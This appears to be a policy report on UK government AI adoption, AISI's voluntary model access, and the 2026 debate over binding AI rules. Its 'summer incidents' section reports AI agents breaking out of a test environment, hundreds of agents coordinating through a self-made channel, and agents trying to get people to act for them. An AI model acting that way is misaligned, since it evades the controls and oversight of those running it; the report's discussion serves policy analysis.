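The three studies are not independent, because both departments were among the twelve organisations in the GDS trial. All three looked at the same product at about the same time, and with some of the same people. All three found that most users liked Copilot and believed it saved them time on writing and summarising. The studies are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, since models have improved enormously since the winter of 2024. But measuring the time saved is still a problem for any department that never recorded how long the work took before.

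### From minutes to money

The trials can be compared roughly with the £45 billion. The National Audit Office puts the cost of public sector staff at £260 billion a year. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6 per cent of a 7.4-hour working day. If every public employee saved that much, and every minute had value, the gain would be worth about £15 billion, less than half of the £36 billion that the government expects from automation. The real gain from an AI office assistant would be lower still, because nurses, teachers and police officers spend much of their day away from a desk, so AI would have to take over whole tasks to reach £36 billion.

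It would also require managers to decide, once a team has spare time, whether to cut posts, take on more cases or do the same work more carefully. The National Audit Office said in July 2026 that departments must plan for AI's effect on staff numbers, roles and skills if they want the efficiency gains. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (Dunton, 2026) connected this directly to the £45 billion and reported that the auditors wanted the Cabinet Office and the Treasury to give departments better guidance. A separate guide for audit committees, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, warns public bodies not to assume that productivity gains will become savings for the whole organisation.

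The government's own planning was at an early stage. On 14 July, a week before Burnham abolished DSIT, its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. He said digital specialists made up about 5 per cent of the civil service and the aim was 10 per cent by 2030. He also wrote, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts", so the government did not know how many of these specialists AI would require.

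The Commons science committee had addressed some of the same issues in June. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary reports, the committee asked for a clear path to the 10 per cent target and for departmental plans to rely less on contractors. It also wanted the government to name departments that neglect basic data security, such as labelling documents in Microsoft 365 by how sensitive they are. Such security matters a good deal for AI assistants because, as the Government Digital Service pointed out, Copilot can find anything its user has permission to open, including files the user should never have had access to. A badly protected file that nobody would have found before can now turn up in an answer.

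### Whether the centre can make departments change

The Taskforce leads on adoption from the prime minister's office, while GDS and i.AI, which build the tools and set the standards but don't run the services, are in DCMS. If the Taskforce decided that every jobcentre should have an AI note-taker, i.AI might build it, but the culture secretary is now responsible for i.AI's priorities. GDS would check it against government standards. DWP would have to pay for it, connect it to its own records and persuade its staff to use it, and could decide that other work was more urgent.

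Departments had this freedom before July too. Mian told the committee that departments decided their own digital objectives and investments. GDS could review their progress twice a year and offer help.

Two of the plan's critics draw opposite lessons from the history of GDS. Dunlop doubts that moving AI to the centre will speed up adoption, because GDS "struggled to implement digital transformation from the Cabinet Office". A member of the House of Lords argues in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled* that GDS had what authority it did because it was close enough to the centre to impose standards that departments would otherwise have ignored. On this view, GDS in DCMS is just one department trying to influence the others.

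GDS's early years support the second view. The coalition government set it up in the Cabinet Office in 2011, and within a few years it had replaced hundreds of government websites with one, GOV.UK. It had a forceful minister, Francis Maude. Departments also needed the Cabinet Office's approval for large spending on technology, and GDS could advise against it, so a department that ignored GDS risked losing its project.

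Maude and the first head of GDS both left their posts in 2015, and the team's influence declined even though it stayed in the Cabinet Office. The decline showed in Verify, GDS's identity service. The government wanted 25 million people to use it by 2020, but by early 2019 only 3.6 million had signed up, and the tax authority had kept its own login system.

In UK Parliament's *Digital transformation in government* (2023), MPs on the Public Accounts Committee counted 11 digital strategies in 25 years and said that governments had "consistently failed" to achieve the transformation they promised. About half of that period came before GDS existed, so the criticism applies more to Whitehall in general than to GDS.

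GDS was in the Cabinet Office in both its strong years and its weak ones, so being there was clearly not enough. The difference was whether a minister was willing to use the power over spending. The location may still have helped, because that power belonged to the centre of government, and a culture secretary would find it much harder to block another department's project. The power to hold up or release money is therefore what matters for the AI Taskforce, and the July announcements did not give it that power.

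The Cabinet Office has tried to lead on AI adoption before. In 2023 its Central Digital and Data Office began working with DSIT on a draft strategy for AI across the public sector. Computer Weekly reported that the draft committed every central department to a costed adoption plan by June 2024. That deadline fell during a general election campaign, and the new government moved the office to DSIT within a week of the vote.

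Staff have lost time to these moves. Laura Gilbert, who used to run i.AI, said that the people affected by the 2024 reorganisation received their new laptops only in the week Burnham announced the next reorganisation. She accused the new government of repeating what the previous two had done "to the exact same people". Her old team has a stake in the argument, but the two-year wait for a few hundred laptops suggests that connecting an AI tool to another department's records will also be slow.

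### The end of digital ID

Burnham's first decision about digital government was to cancel the national digital ID, which Starmer had announced in September 2025, at first as compulsory proof of the right to work in Britain. Starmer dropped the compulsory part in January 2026 after protests from MPs and privacy campaigners, and ministers began to present the ID as a convenient way to use public services. The plan was to link the information that different departments hold about a person, so the ID would have affected the same services as AI programmes, although it was not one itself.

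Burnham announced the cancellation of the new ID scheme the weekend before he took office. He had warned in 2025 that it could take up a huge amount of time and come to nothing, like an earlier ID card scheme he had worked on as a junior Home Office minister in the 2000s. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, thought he was right to stop it before the technical work began.

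Burnham handled the announcement less well. PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026) reported that Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, apologised to officials on the project because they had not heard about the decision first. Officials also wondered what he had cancelled, since much of the government's digital identity work would continue, including One Login, a single account for government services, and the GOV.UK Wallet, which is to hold a digital driving licence. Burnham's spokesperson said the decision ended the consultation and the preparations in departments. By then the government had spent about £15 million.

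The bigger argument was about money, because Burnham said the savings would help pay for removing VAT, the sales tax, from household electricity bills from 1 October. AGCC's *Burnham unveils VAT cut on electricity bills as first major policy* put the cost of the tax cut at £850 million in 2026-27 and its value to an average household at about £45 a year. So it mattered whether anyone had worked out the cost of the ID scheme and whether the scheme had a budget.

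The only official costing of the digital ID scheme came in November 2025, when the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's independent economic forecasts, estimated £1.8 billion over three years. Biometric Update's *First official cost estimate for UK govt digital ID plan* breaks this down into £1.3 billion of investment and £0.5 billion of running costs. Two weeks later Josh Simons, the minister answering for the scheme, called the figure an early estimate and said, "We do not recognise it as an accurate cost", according to Parallel Parliament's *Identity Cards* (2025). Simons went on to advise Burnham before the handover.

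The scheme had no budget. Ministers had said that departments would pay for it from existing funds, but the forecasters noted that nobody had yet identified the savings. Burnham's spokesperson argued that departments could now redirect what they would have spent. They could do so only if they had already found the money, and the evidence suggests that they had not. Darren Jones, who had run the scheme until Burnham sacked him, called the new plan "unfunded". Helen Miller, the director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, said the government would still have to make about £850 million of unspecified cuts.

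The critics have the stronger argument. Even if the £1.8 billion had already been set aside, it would have provided £600 million a year, less than the tax cut costs, and run out after three years. Burnham avoided a future expense, which is worth something, but he freed up no cash. Lucy Powell, Labour's deputy leader and an ally of Burnham, more or less conceded this when she said the savings might not be large. Eastern Eye's *Burnham shelves digital ID scheme in cost of living push* quotes her describing the decision as "one small example of reprioritising".

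### August to December 2026

Most of what the government announced about AI in public services after July concerned who was responsible for it and how staff would learn to use it. Government Transformation Magazine's *Monthly recap* for August led with the creation of the Taskforce. Later that month, the government offered AI training to mayoral authorities. The November Budget included money to protect schools, hospitals and councils from AI-assisted attacks. The most specific result ministers reported that autumn also concerned security, where the government used AI to find flaws in its software.

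Perhaps the most useful change was a small addition to Antonia Romeo's published objectives as cabinet secretary. In early November she added leading the adoption of AI in the civil service (Hill, 2026, *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*). Romeo manages the permanent secretaries, so she can ask each of them what they have done about AI and take the answer into account when she judges their performance. Neither Narayan nor GDS can do this. However, she cannot give them money for it, and her objective is easy to meet because it has no numerical target.

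Hill, of the think tank Re:State, was not optimistic, describing a civil service weary of reforms that promised too much and of the same ideas coming round again. In a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026) warned of a "burning platform", a situation too dangerous to stay in. The Institute for Government replied in *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* that urgent reform had to follow.

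The two large projects that GDS had held up in June, AI tutoring and NHS diagnostics, both began under Starmer. They belong to the education and health departments, so they will be an early test of whether the Taskforce can help projects it does not own. DCMS has also taken over some of DSIT's deadlines. Mian had promised a digital workforce strategy by the end of December 2026 and better pay for specialists by March 2027.

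## AI security and regulation since July

In the autumn of 2026 ministers announced much more about the dangers of AI than about its use in public services. Narayan made statements to Parliament on 7 September and 12 October, and Burnham addressed the subject on 30 November, three days after a cyberattack on DWP. Both relied heavily on AISI, which had moved to the centre of government in July without gaining any new powers. By the end of November the government had not announced an AI bill, and the closest thing to one, a cyber security bill, was still going through Parliament.

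### What AISI does and how it gets access

In his September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) said that AISI tests advanced models, works with developers to make them safer before release, and gives ministers independent evidence about the risks. For example, AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete. In May it reported that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the latest models were well ahead of the trend. Doubling every five months is about fivefold growth in a year, so test results go out of date quickly.

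AISI tries to see models before their public release, while the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them after release.

Companies give AISI this access voluntarily. AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They think the voluntary arrangement has worked well so far. They credit the pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that several other countries' institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

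The arrangement broke down temporarily in September. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent the previous weeks working with the companies and the US government to maintain AISI's access. Some of the talks took place at the United Nations in New York, and some at a meeting of AI developers that the king hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

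This interruption came from Washington, not from DSIT's closure, which opponents had warned would slow AISI down. Keeping DSIT open would not have prevented the interruption. A legal right to test models might not have prevented it either, because most of the companies are American and would have had to choose between a British law and a request from their own government. But a legal right would at least have given them a reason to refuse.

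### Where AISI went in July

The fact sheet put AISI in the Cabinet Office, while the press release put it in the OPMC. The first official statement, on 21 July, supports the fact sheet. According to MLex's summary in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), the statement moved AI policy and "engagement with the AI Security Institute" to the Cabinet Office and created the AI Taskforce inside the OPMC.

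On 30 November, four months after DSIT closed, AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT, at the foot of the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

Most likely, AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office and the press release used "OPMC" loosely to mean the centre of government as a whole. The government does not seem to have corrected either document. The difference matters little because Haigh is the senior minister for both the Cabinet Office and OPMC.

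### What the move changed

The move did not change AISI's legal position or how it gets access to models, but it probably gave the institute a shorter route to the prime minister. Henry de Zoete, its director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the pace of AI development, and Burnham read parts of their letter to MPs the next day. While AISI was in DSIT, a warning like this would normally have gone through the technology secretary. But Hogarth reported directly to Sunak in 2023, when AISI's predecessor was in the same department, so a prime minister can arrange to hear from the institute directly wherever it is.

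The new location may also have a drawback. It puts AISI, whose job includes finding reasons to be careful with AI, close to the Taskforce, whose job is to spread AI through the public sector, and Leung works for both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not lead the use of AI in public services, because doing so would overstretch its technical staff. Another reason is AISI's independence, since people may trust its tests less if it also has adoption targets to meet. There is no sign so far that ministers have asked AISI to take on this role.

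### The summer incidents

Narayan made his September statement because AI agents had repeatedly done things over the summer that the people running them had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents set up their own communication channel and coordinated over several days. Some agents tried to get real people to do things for them.

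All of this happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its own test. When it detected the incident, it stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they run. The incident is embarrassing for a body that advises others on controlling AI, but AISI did what the government wants developers to do when something goes wrong.

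Narayan told MPs that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, the problem is getting developers to follow existing advice, and new rules on what they should do may be unnecessary. But he also said that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. The two statements are compatible if the first is about those running the agents and the second about those whose systems the agents reached. In that case, an organisation can follow all the rules and still depend on the precautions of an AI developer it has never dealt with, which is a good argument for making those precautions compulsory.

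### The package of 12 October

Narayan's second statement covered five subjects. The table separates what the government had already done from what it was promising to do.

| Subject | Done by 12 October | Promised | Body responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing new models | Tests under way on the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Nothing specific | AISI |
| Weaknesses in government software | Two pilots found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments | An "urgent extension" of the programme | Government Cyber Unit |
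| Incidents caused by AI agents | Planning had started | A specialist team or system for responding to major incidents | Cabinet Office, with the National Cyber Security Centre, DCMS and AISI |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No changes yet | To consider adding protections against AI risks | None named |
| Verifying developers' claims | Nothing yet | To explore how British hardware expertise could help | None named |

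The software pilots are the most solid achievement on the list. They addressed an average of about two and a half weaknesses per code repository, where programmers keep a piece of software's source code. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the weaknesses were or how many remain, and "addressed" may include measures short of a full fix. Narayan did not name the 18 departments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pilots had checked any of DWP's software before the attack in November.

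The Government Cyber Unit presumably belongs to DCMS, which took over government cyber security from DSIT. If so, the best result in a Cabinet Office statement came from a team in another department.

The testing of Gemini 4 Argon mattered mainly as proof that AISI had its access back. Narayan gave no results.

The plan for incidents involving AI agents already had funding. He had told Parliament in September that the Defence Investment Plan contained £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to such incidents. He did not say how the money would be split between them. In October he described the government as taking "the first steps". Deciding who takes charge when an agent causes serious harm is the harder part, because four bodies have a role in the planning.

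Verification was the vaguest of the five, with Narayan promising only to explore it. Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for how it built a model and is running it. Equipment in a data centre could in principle record some of this in a form that inspectors could check without seeing the company's secrets. If governments ever agree limits on AI development, they will need something like this to know whether others are keeping to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest verification as one of a few large research projects that AISI could take on with ARIA, the research funding agency.

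### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced this bill in 2025, after years of preparation. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that broke the rules would face larger fines. These duties mostly apply to the likely victims of an attack, and the bill was not designed to control the companies that build AI models.

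The government then began adding AI to the bill. In his October statement, Narayan mentioned three possibilities: reporting near misses, reducing risks that spread between organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on the last of these. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would come later, through consultation with industry and secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under powers granted by an act).

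Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what seems to be the same amendment in more alarming terms. Smith wrote that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. If Smith is right, the amendment could give Britain some of the legal access to models that AISI lacks. Both descriptions may be fair, since a power to investigate incidents would be of little use without a power to inspect. But much depends on the secondary legislation, so it is too early to say how far the government would go.

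The Lords National Resilience Committee reported on 16 November that the bill still fell short of the security standards the country needed, and that the government "appears complacent" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee wanted the rules to cover more organisations, and it wanted regulators to have enough staff and money to enforce them.

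Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that on 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill. This is normally one of the last stages, when the two Houses settle the differences between their versions. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office wrote that the government "will pass" it.

The same announcement promised another amendment, committing ministers to review whether the new rules, which would impose duties on water companies and data centres, should also cover government services. Three days earlier, attackers had forced DWP to take its benefits website offline.

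### The government's position on regulation

Narayan has neither proposed nor ruled out an AI law. In his September statement he said ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections in the Cyber Assessment Framework, which organisations use to judge their defences, in a forthcoming statutory code of practice, and in technical guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. All three are part of the existing cyber security system.

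In his September reply to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but that his article in the Times "sets out the Government's approach to AI regulation".

The reply commits the government to very little. Narayan described the safety of the British people as the "overriding priority" and promised to keep examining whether existing institutions and rules were adequate. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allows for a law but does not make one more likely.

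At the start of October, Narayan seemed worried about too much pessimism. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Less than two weeks later, he gave a speech at Imperial College London that was mostly about protecting the public. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone, because it also needed scientists and institutions able to understand AI and respond when it goes wrong.

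He supported this with a story from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which at first had only four inspectors for thousands of mills.

The example better supports his critics' case. The factory inspectors were useful because they had an act of Parliament to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has far more expert staff than the first inspectorate, but it has no comparable act to enforce and gets access only when a company allows it.

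### The case for binding rules

The fullest case for legislation is in *Guardrails for growth*, which Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so the government could not dismiss the report as opposition politics. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

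The most serious weakness in the current system is that neither AISI nor ministers have a power designed to stop the release of a model that AISI considers dangerous. If AISI found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company believed its safeguards were good enough, AISI could publish its concerns or take them to ministers.

The committee listed ten gaps, including:

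- no official definition of which risks are acceptable
- no legal right for the government to test models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over how companies train models and use them internally before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's use
- weak protection for whistleblowers

It recommended combining several kinds of law, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, new digital rights for the public and criminal penalties for misuse. It also proposed an international convention.

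The committee's economic argument was that people will use AI more if they trust it. The committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure is the top of a wide range, and nobody knows how much of it depends on regulation. The argument still matters politically because the committee presented safety rules as a way to get the growth that ministers want.

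Other parliamentarians had made narrower demands. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called in early September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and that critics replied that Britain would also have to rely less on foreign technology. A British order could cut off a service in Britain but could not easily switch off a model running in an American data centre.

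The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, focused more on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. It described problems at every stage, from how companies design systems to who is legally liable when one causes harm. The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November.

### How the government answers

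Ministers' best argument against a purely British law is that AI crosses borders. Narayan said at Imperial that companies distribute capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself. Byrne's committee partly agreed, noting that most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's legal reach.

The argument is strong for open-weight models, because a law cannot do much about a file that people have already downloaded from a server abroad. It is weaker for models that companies run themselves and sell to British customers, because Britain can set conditions for doing business in the country. Google DeepMind is also based in London.

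The government could reasonably say that the models are changing too fast to know yet what a good law would require, and the committee agreed that regulation needs to be more flexible. But some of the committee's proposals do not depend on predicting the technology. A duty to report incidents, for example, would have been useful last summer and would probably be useful for future models.

Ministers already agree with much of the critics' reasoning. Narayan told Parliament in October that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models. But under the existing arrangements, the government still relies on those companies to let it check the risks itself. By convention, ministers reply to a Commons committee report within two months, so a formal answer to Byrne's report is due in January 2027.

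### Burnham's intervention on 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, began its questioning of Burnham with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on Friday 27 November. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials had taken services offline as a precaution, so people could not make or update claims online. Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that anyone had taken personal data.

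He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Victims may have become better at recognising the use of AI, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

Burnham then turned to AISI's letter, in which De Zoete and Burnikell had told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) also quotes their statement that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, and their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once the acceleration was under way.

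This warning also exposes a limit of AISI's work, which mainly involves testing finished or nearly finished models. Testing before public release may come too late if the danger comes from what a company does with a model inside its own laboratory. Byrne's committee had identified the same gap two weeks earlier.

Burnham proposed four principles, or "guardrails", for an international agreement. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which goes further than the version of that principle his office published.

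Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, also wrote to the MPs, and his office released the two-page letter that evening. He had made his main commitments that afternoon, in his evidence and in the accompanying announcement:

| Commitment | Who acts | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cabinet committee on AI | Burnham, as chair | No date given |
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | The G20, a group of large economies | During Britain's presidency in 2027 |
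| Details of new international standards for discussion | AISI | Before the G20 meeting in Miami |
| Sharing AISI's expertise with other countries | AISI | No date given |
| An urgent investigation of the DWP attack, and a review of its lessons | Government and DWP | No date given |
| A rapid review of all departments' cyber defences | Romeo, who commissions it | No date given |
| Passing the cyber bill, with a review of whether to cover government services | Ministers and Parliament | No date given |
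| A National Cyber Action Plan | Government | 9 December |

None of these would by itself put a legal duty on an AI developer. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests, which is how the system already worked. His larger ambition, the Manchester Compact, depends on the agreement of other governments, including the one that tried to delay AISI's access in September.

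Byrne welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would accept them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which Byrne said had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought "intervention is needed". That is encouraging, but a company can support intervention in general and still object to government experts in its laboratory.

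## Which decisions on AI Number 10 controls

Burnham could question the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a Saturday and announce a cabinet committee on AI the following Monday without anyone's permission. But to change what companies or public services do with AI, he usually needs another minister's legal powers, funding from the chancellor or the staff of a department he does not run. The July reorganisation gave him more control over some policy tools but did not change who controls most of the others.

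| Lever | Who decides in law | Who decides in practice | Effect of the July changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | Nobody, since a strategy has no legal force | The prime minister, with the cabinet's agreement | Moved from DSIT to the centre |
| Appointments | The king appoints ministers; civil servants compete for posts | The prime minister, for ministers and political advisers | Same power, but more AI posts close to him |
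| Spending | Parliament, at the Treasury's request | The chancellor | None |
| Legislation | Parliament | The cabinet, which chooses the government's bills | The Cabinet Office seems to lead on AI |
| Regulation | Regulators, under their own acts | Regulators, though ministers influence who runs them | DCMS took over DSIT's role with Ofcom and the Information Commission |
| Procurement | Each public body | Departments, with some central checks | No new rules |
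| Delivery | Secretaries of state and local bodies | Departments, hospitals, councils and police forces | A Taskforce to encourage them |

### Strategy and appointments

The July reorganisation made the most difference to AI strategy. Responsibility for it moved from a secretary of state with her own department to teams that work for the prime minister or alongside him. The Cabinet Office wrote that the Taskforce would "deliver the Prime Minister's AI agenda". Once the cabinet agrees a strategy, ministers have to support it in public or resign, but the agreement does not provide money or legal powers to carry it out.

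The AI committee that Burnham announced in November may matter more than anything he did in July. A cabinet committee's decisions bind ministers just as the cabinet's do, and its chair sums up what has been decided. The Prime Minister's Office says this committee will cover the opportunities of AI as well as its safety, so Burnham could use it to settle disputes about AI in hospitals as well as about cyberattacks.

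Burnham's power over appointments is strong, but it predates the reorganisation. Prime ministers choose ministers, approve political advisers and can bring in an outsider such as Vallance. They have much less say over officials, because the law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through open competition. The prime minister makes the final choice of permanent secretaries, but only from candidates a panel has found suitable.

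### The Treasury and the autumn Budget

Parliament votes money to departments every year, and the Treasury decides how much to ask for. It sets limits for each department in a spending review, usually for several years at a time. Within those limits, a department still needs the Treasury's consent for projects above a certain size and for anything novel or contentious, which could include many AI projects. The prime minister has the title of First Lord of the Treasury, but the chancellor runs the department. Burnham could overrule his chancellor, John Healey, or sack him. Either would do political damage, so most disputes between a prime minister and a chancellor end in a bargain.

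Healey's first Budget, presented on 28 October, contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office later gave figures for the Budget and the previous spending review combined that match this total, so some of the money may not have been new.

The Treasury had released many of the details four days earlier, in the names of Healey, Narayan and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes these sums:

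| Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Defence against biological threats, including an AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| A National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |
| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year |

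The first four items, all for security, total £415 million. Burnham had made AI safety his theme in New York a month earlier, so the chancellor's choices fitted his priorities. But none of these sums is money the Taskforce can offer a reluctant department.

The new laboratory will also depend on the AI companies. The government is putting £100 million into it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies set the price. The arrangement is useful, but the government is accepting large gifts from two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

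### The legal powers of secretaries of state

In law there is only one office of secretary of state, which several ministers hold at once, and any of them can use most of its powers. Burnham could therefore close DSIT without first asking Parliament to amend every act the department had administered. He cannot use those powers because he is not a secretary of state. Haigh can, as first secretary of state, so the Cabinet Office has a minister who could exercise new powers over AI if Parliament created them.

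A secretary of state using a legal power has to consider the relevant facts, follow a fair procedure and make the decision personally or through her own ministers and officials. A court can cancel the decision if someone else really made it. In a case from 1970, the housing minister had refused to let a company called Lavender dig gravel from farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide.

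If an act gives a decision to the health secretary, Burnham can tell her what he thinks and remind her of the government's policy, and she can give both a lot of weight. But if she signs what Number 10 sends her without making the decision herself, she risks losing in court. Ministers who want to keep their jobs usually find lawful reasons to agree with the prime minister, so this protection is weaker than it sounds.

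### Regulators

Britain has no general AI regulator. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI in their fields. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, does this when a bank uses AI to decide on loans.

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. The secretary of state can set priorities that Ofcom must take into account, and in limited circumstances can make it change a draft code of practice. Ministers also appoint Ofcom's chair, but they cannot tell Ofcom which company to investigate or how much to fine it. The Information Commission has similar protection under data protection law, and the king can remove its chair only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

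The July reorganisation changed which minister these two regulators deal with, but not their legal independence. If Burnham wanted Ofcom to be tougher on a chatbot, he could ask Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, to revise its priorities, or ask Parliament for a new law. Revising the priorities would take months, and a new law would probably take longer. This slowness is deliberate, because regulators are independent partly to protect companies from a minister's sudden change of mind.

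### Procurement and delivery

Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies run their own competitions for large contracts, and a losing bidder can sue. Burnham doesn't sign the contracts. On his first day he promised procurement that favours British industry, but trade agreements limit how far he can go, except where national security is at stake.

In Verdict, Dwayne Stewart, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, expected "tightening central control over strategic technologies" and more freedom for departments over everyday buying. He thought this could speed things up if departments had skilled buyers. His forecast is plausible, but the July announcement contained no new buying rules.

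Number 10 has least control over delivery. Each department has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary, who must be satisfied that spending is lawful and good value. If not satisfied, the accounting officer can refuse to go ahead until the department's own minister gives a written instruction, which Parliament's auditors will see. The prime minister cannot give that instruction for another department. He has even less control outside the civil service, because councils, hospital trusts and chief constables have their own legal responsibilities.

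### A chatbot for passport applicants

To show how confusing the new arrangements were, The Spectator's *Burnham's AI shakeup is a shambles* (2026) joked that someone with a problem applying for a passport should speak to Nandy, and someone who wanted to put a chatbot in the Passport Office should speak to Romeo. The joke leaves out the Home Office, which runs the Passport Office and would make nearly all the decisions.

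Officials in the Passport Office would normally propose the chatbot and write a business case. The Home Office would pay for it, largely out of passport fees, and could approve it alone unless the cost was high or the Treasury considered the project novel. The Home Office could then buy a product or ask i.AI to build one. GDS, which runs the website where people apply, would check the chatbot against its standards.

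The Home Office would also have to assess the risks to applicants' personal data. If it found a high risk that it could not reduce, it would have to consult the Information Commission before starting. Once the chatbot was running, the home secretary would answer to Parliament for any bad advice it gave.

None of this has to go through the Taskforce, though it could suggest the project or share what other departments had learned. If the Home Office said no, Romeo or Narayan could object and then take the dispute to Burnham's AI committee, but a prime minister is unlikely to spend a meeting on passport queries, so the refusal would probably stand.

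Almost all of this was true before July. The main change is that GDS and i.AI now answer to Nandy instead of Liz Kendall, which hardly affects the Home Office.

### A law requiring companies to submit models for testing

Burnham has far more control over whether this law gets started. Narayan would probably propose it, because he has been answering for the government on AI regulation, although Reynolds also has a claim. The proposing minister would ask the rest of the cabinet to agree, often in a letter that sets a deadline for objections. This is why Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wanted to know whether such a letter existed. Narayan's denial covers only one week, but it suggests that a bill was not close.

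After that, the cabinet would have to find time for the bill among the others ministers want. Government lawyers would draft it, and both Houses would debate it. Labour has a large majority in the Commons but none in the Lords. By convention, peers do not block the governing party's manifesto promises, and Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Starmer did not introduce them in his two years in office. The main obstacle so far has been the government's own reluctance, which a prime minister can influence.

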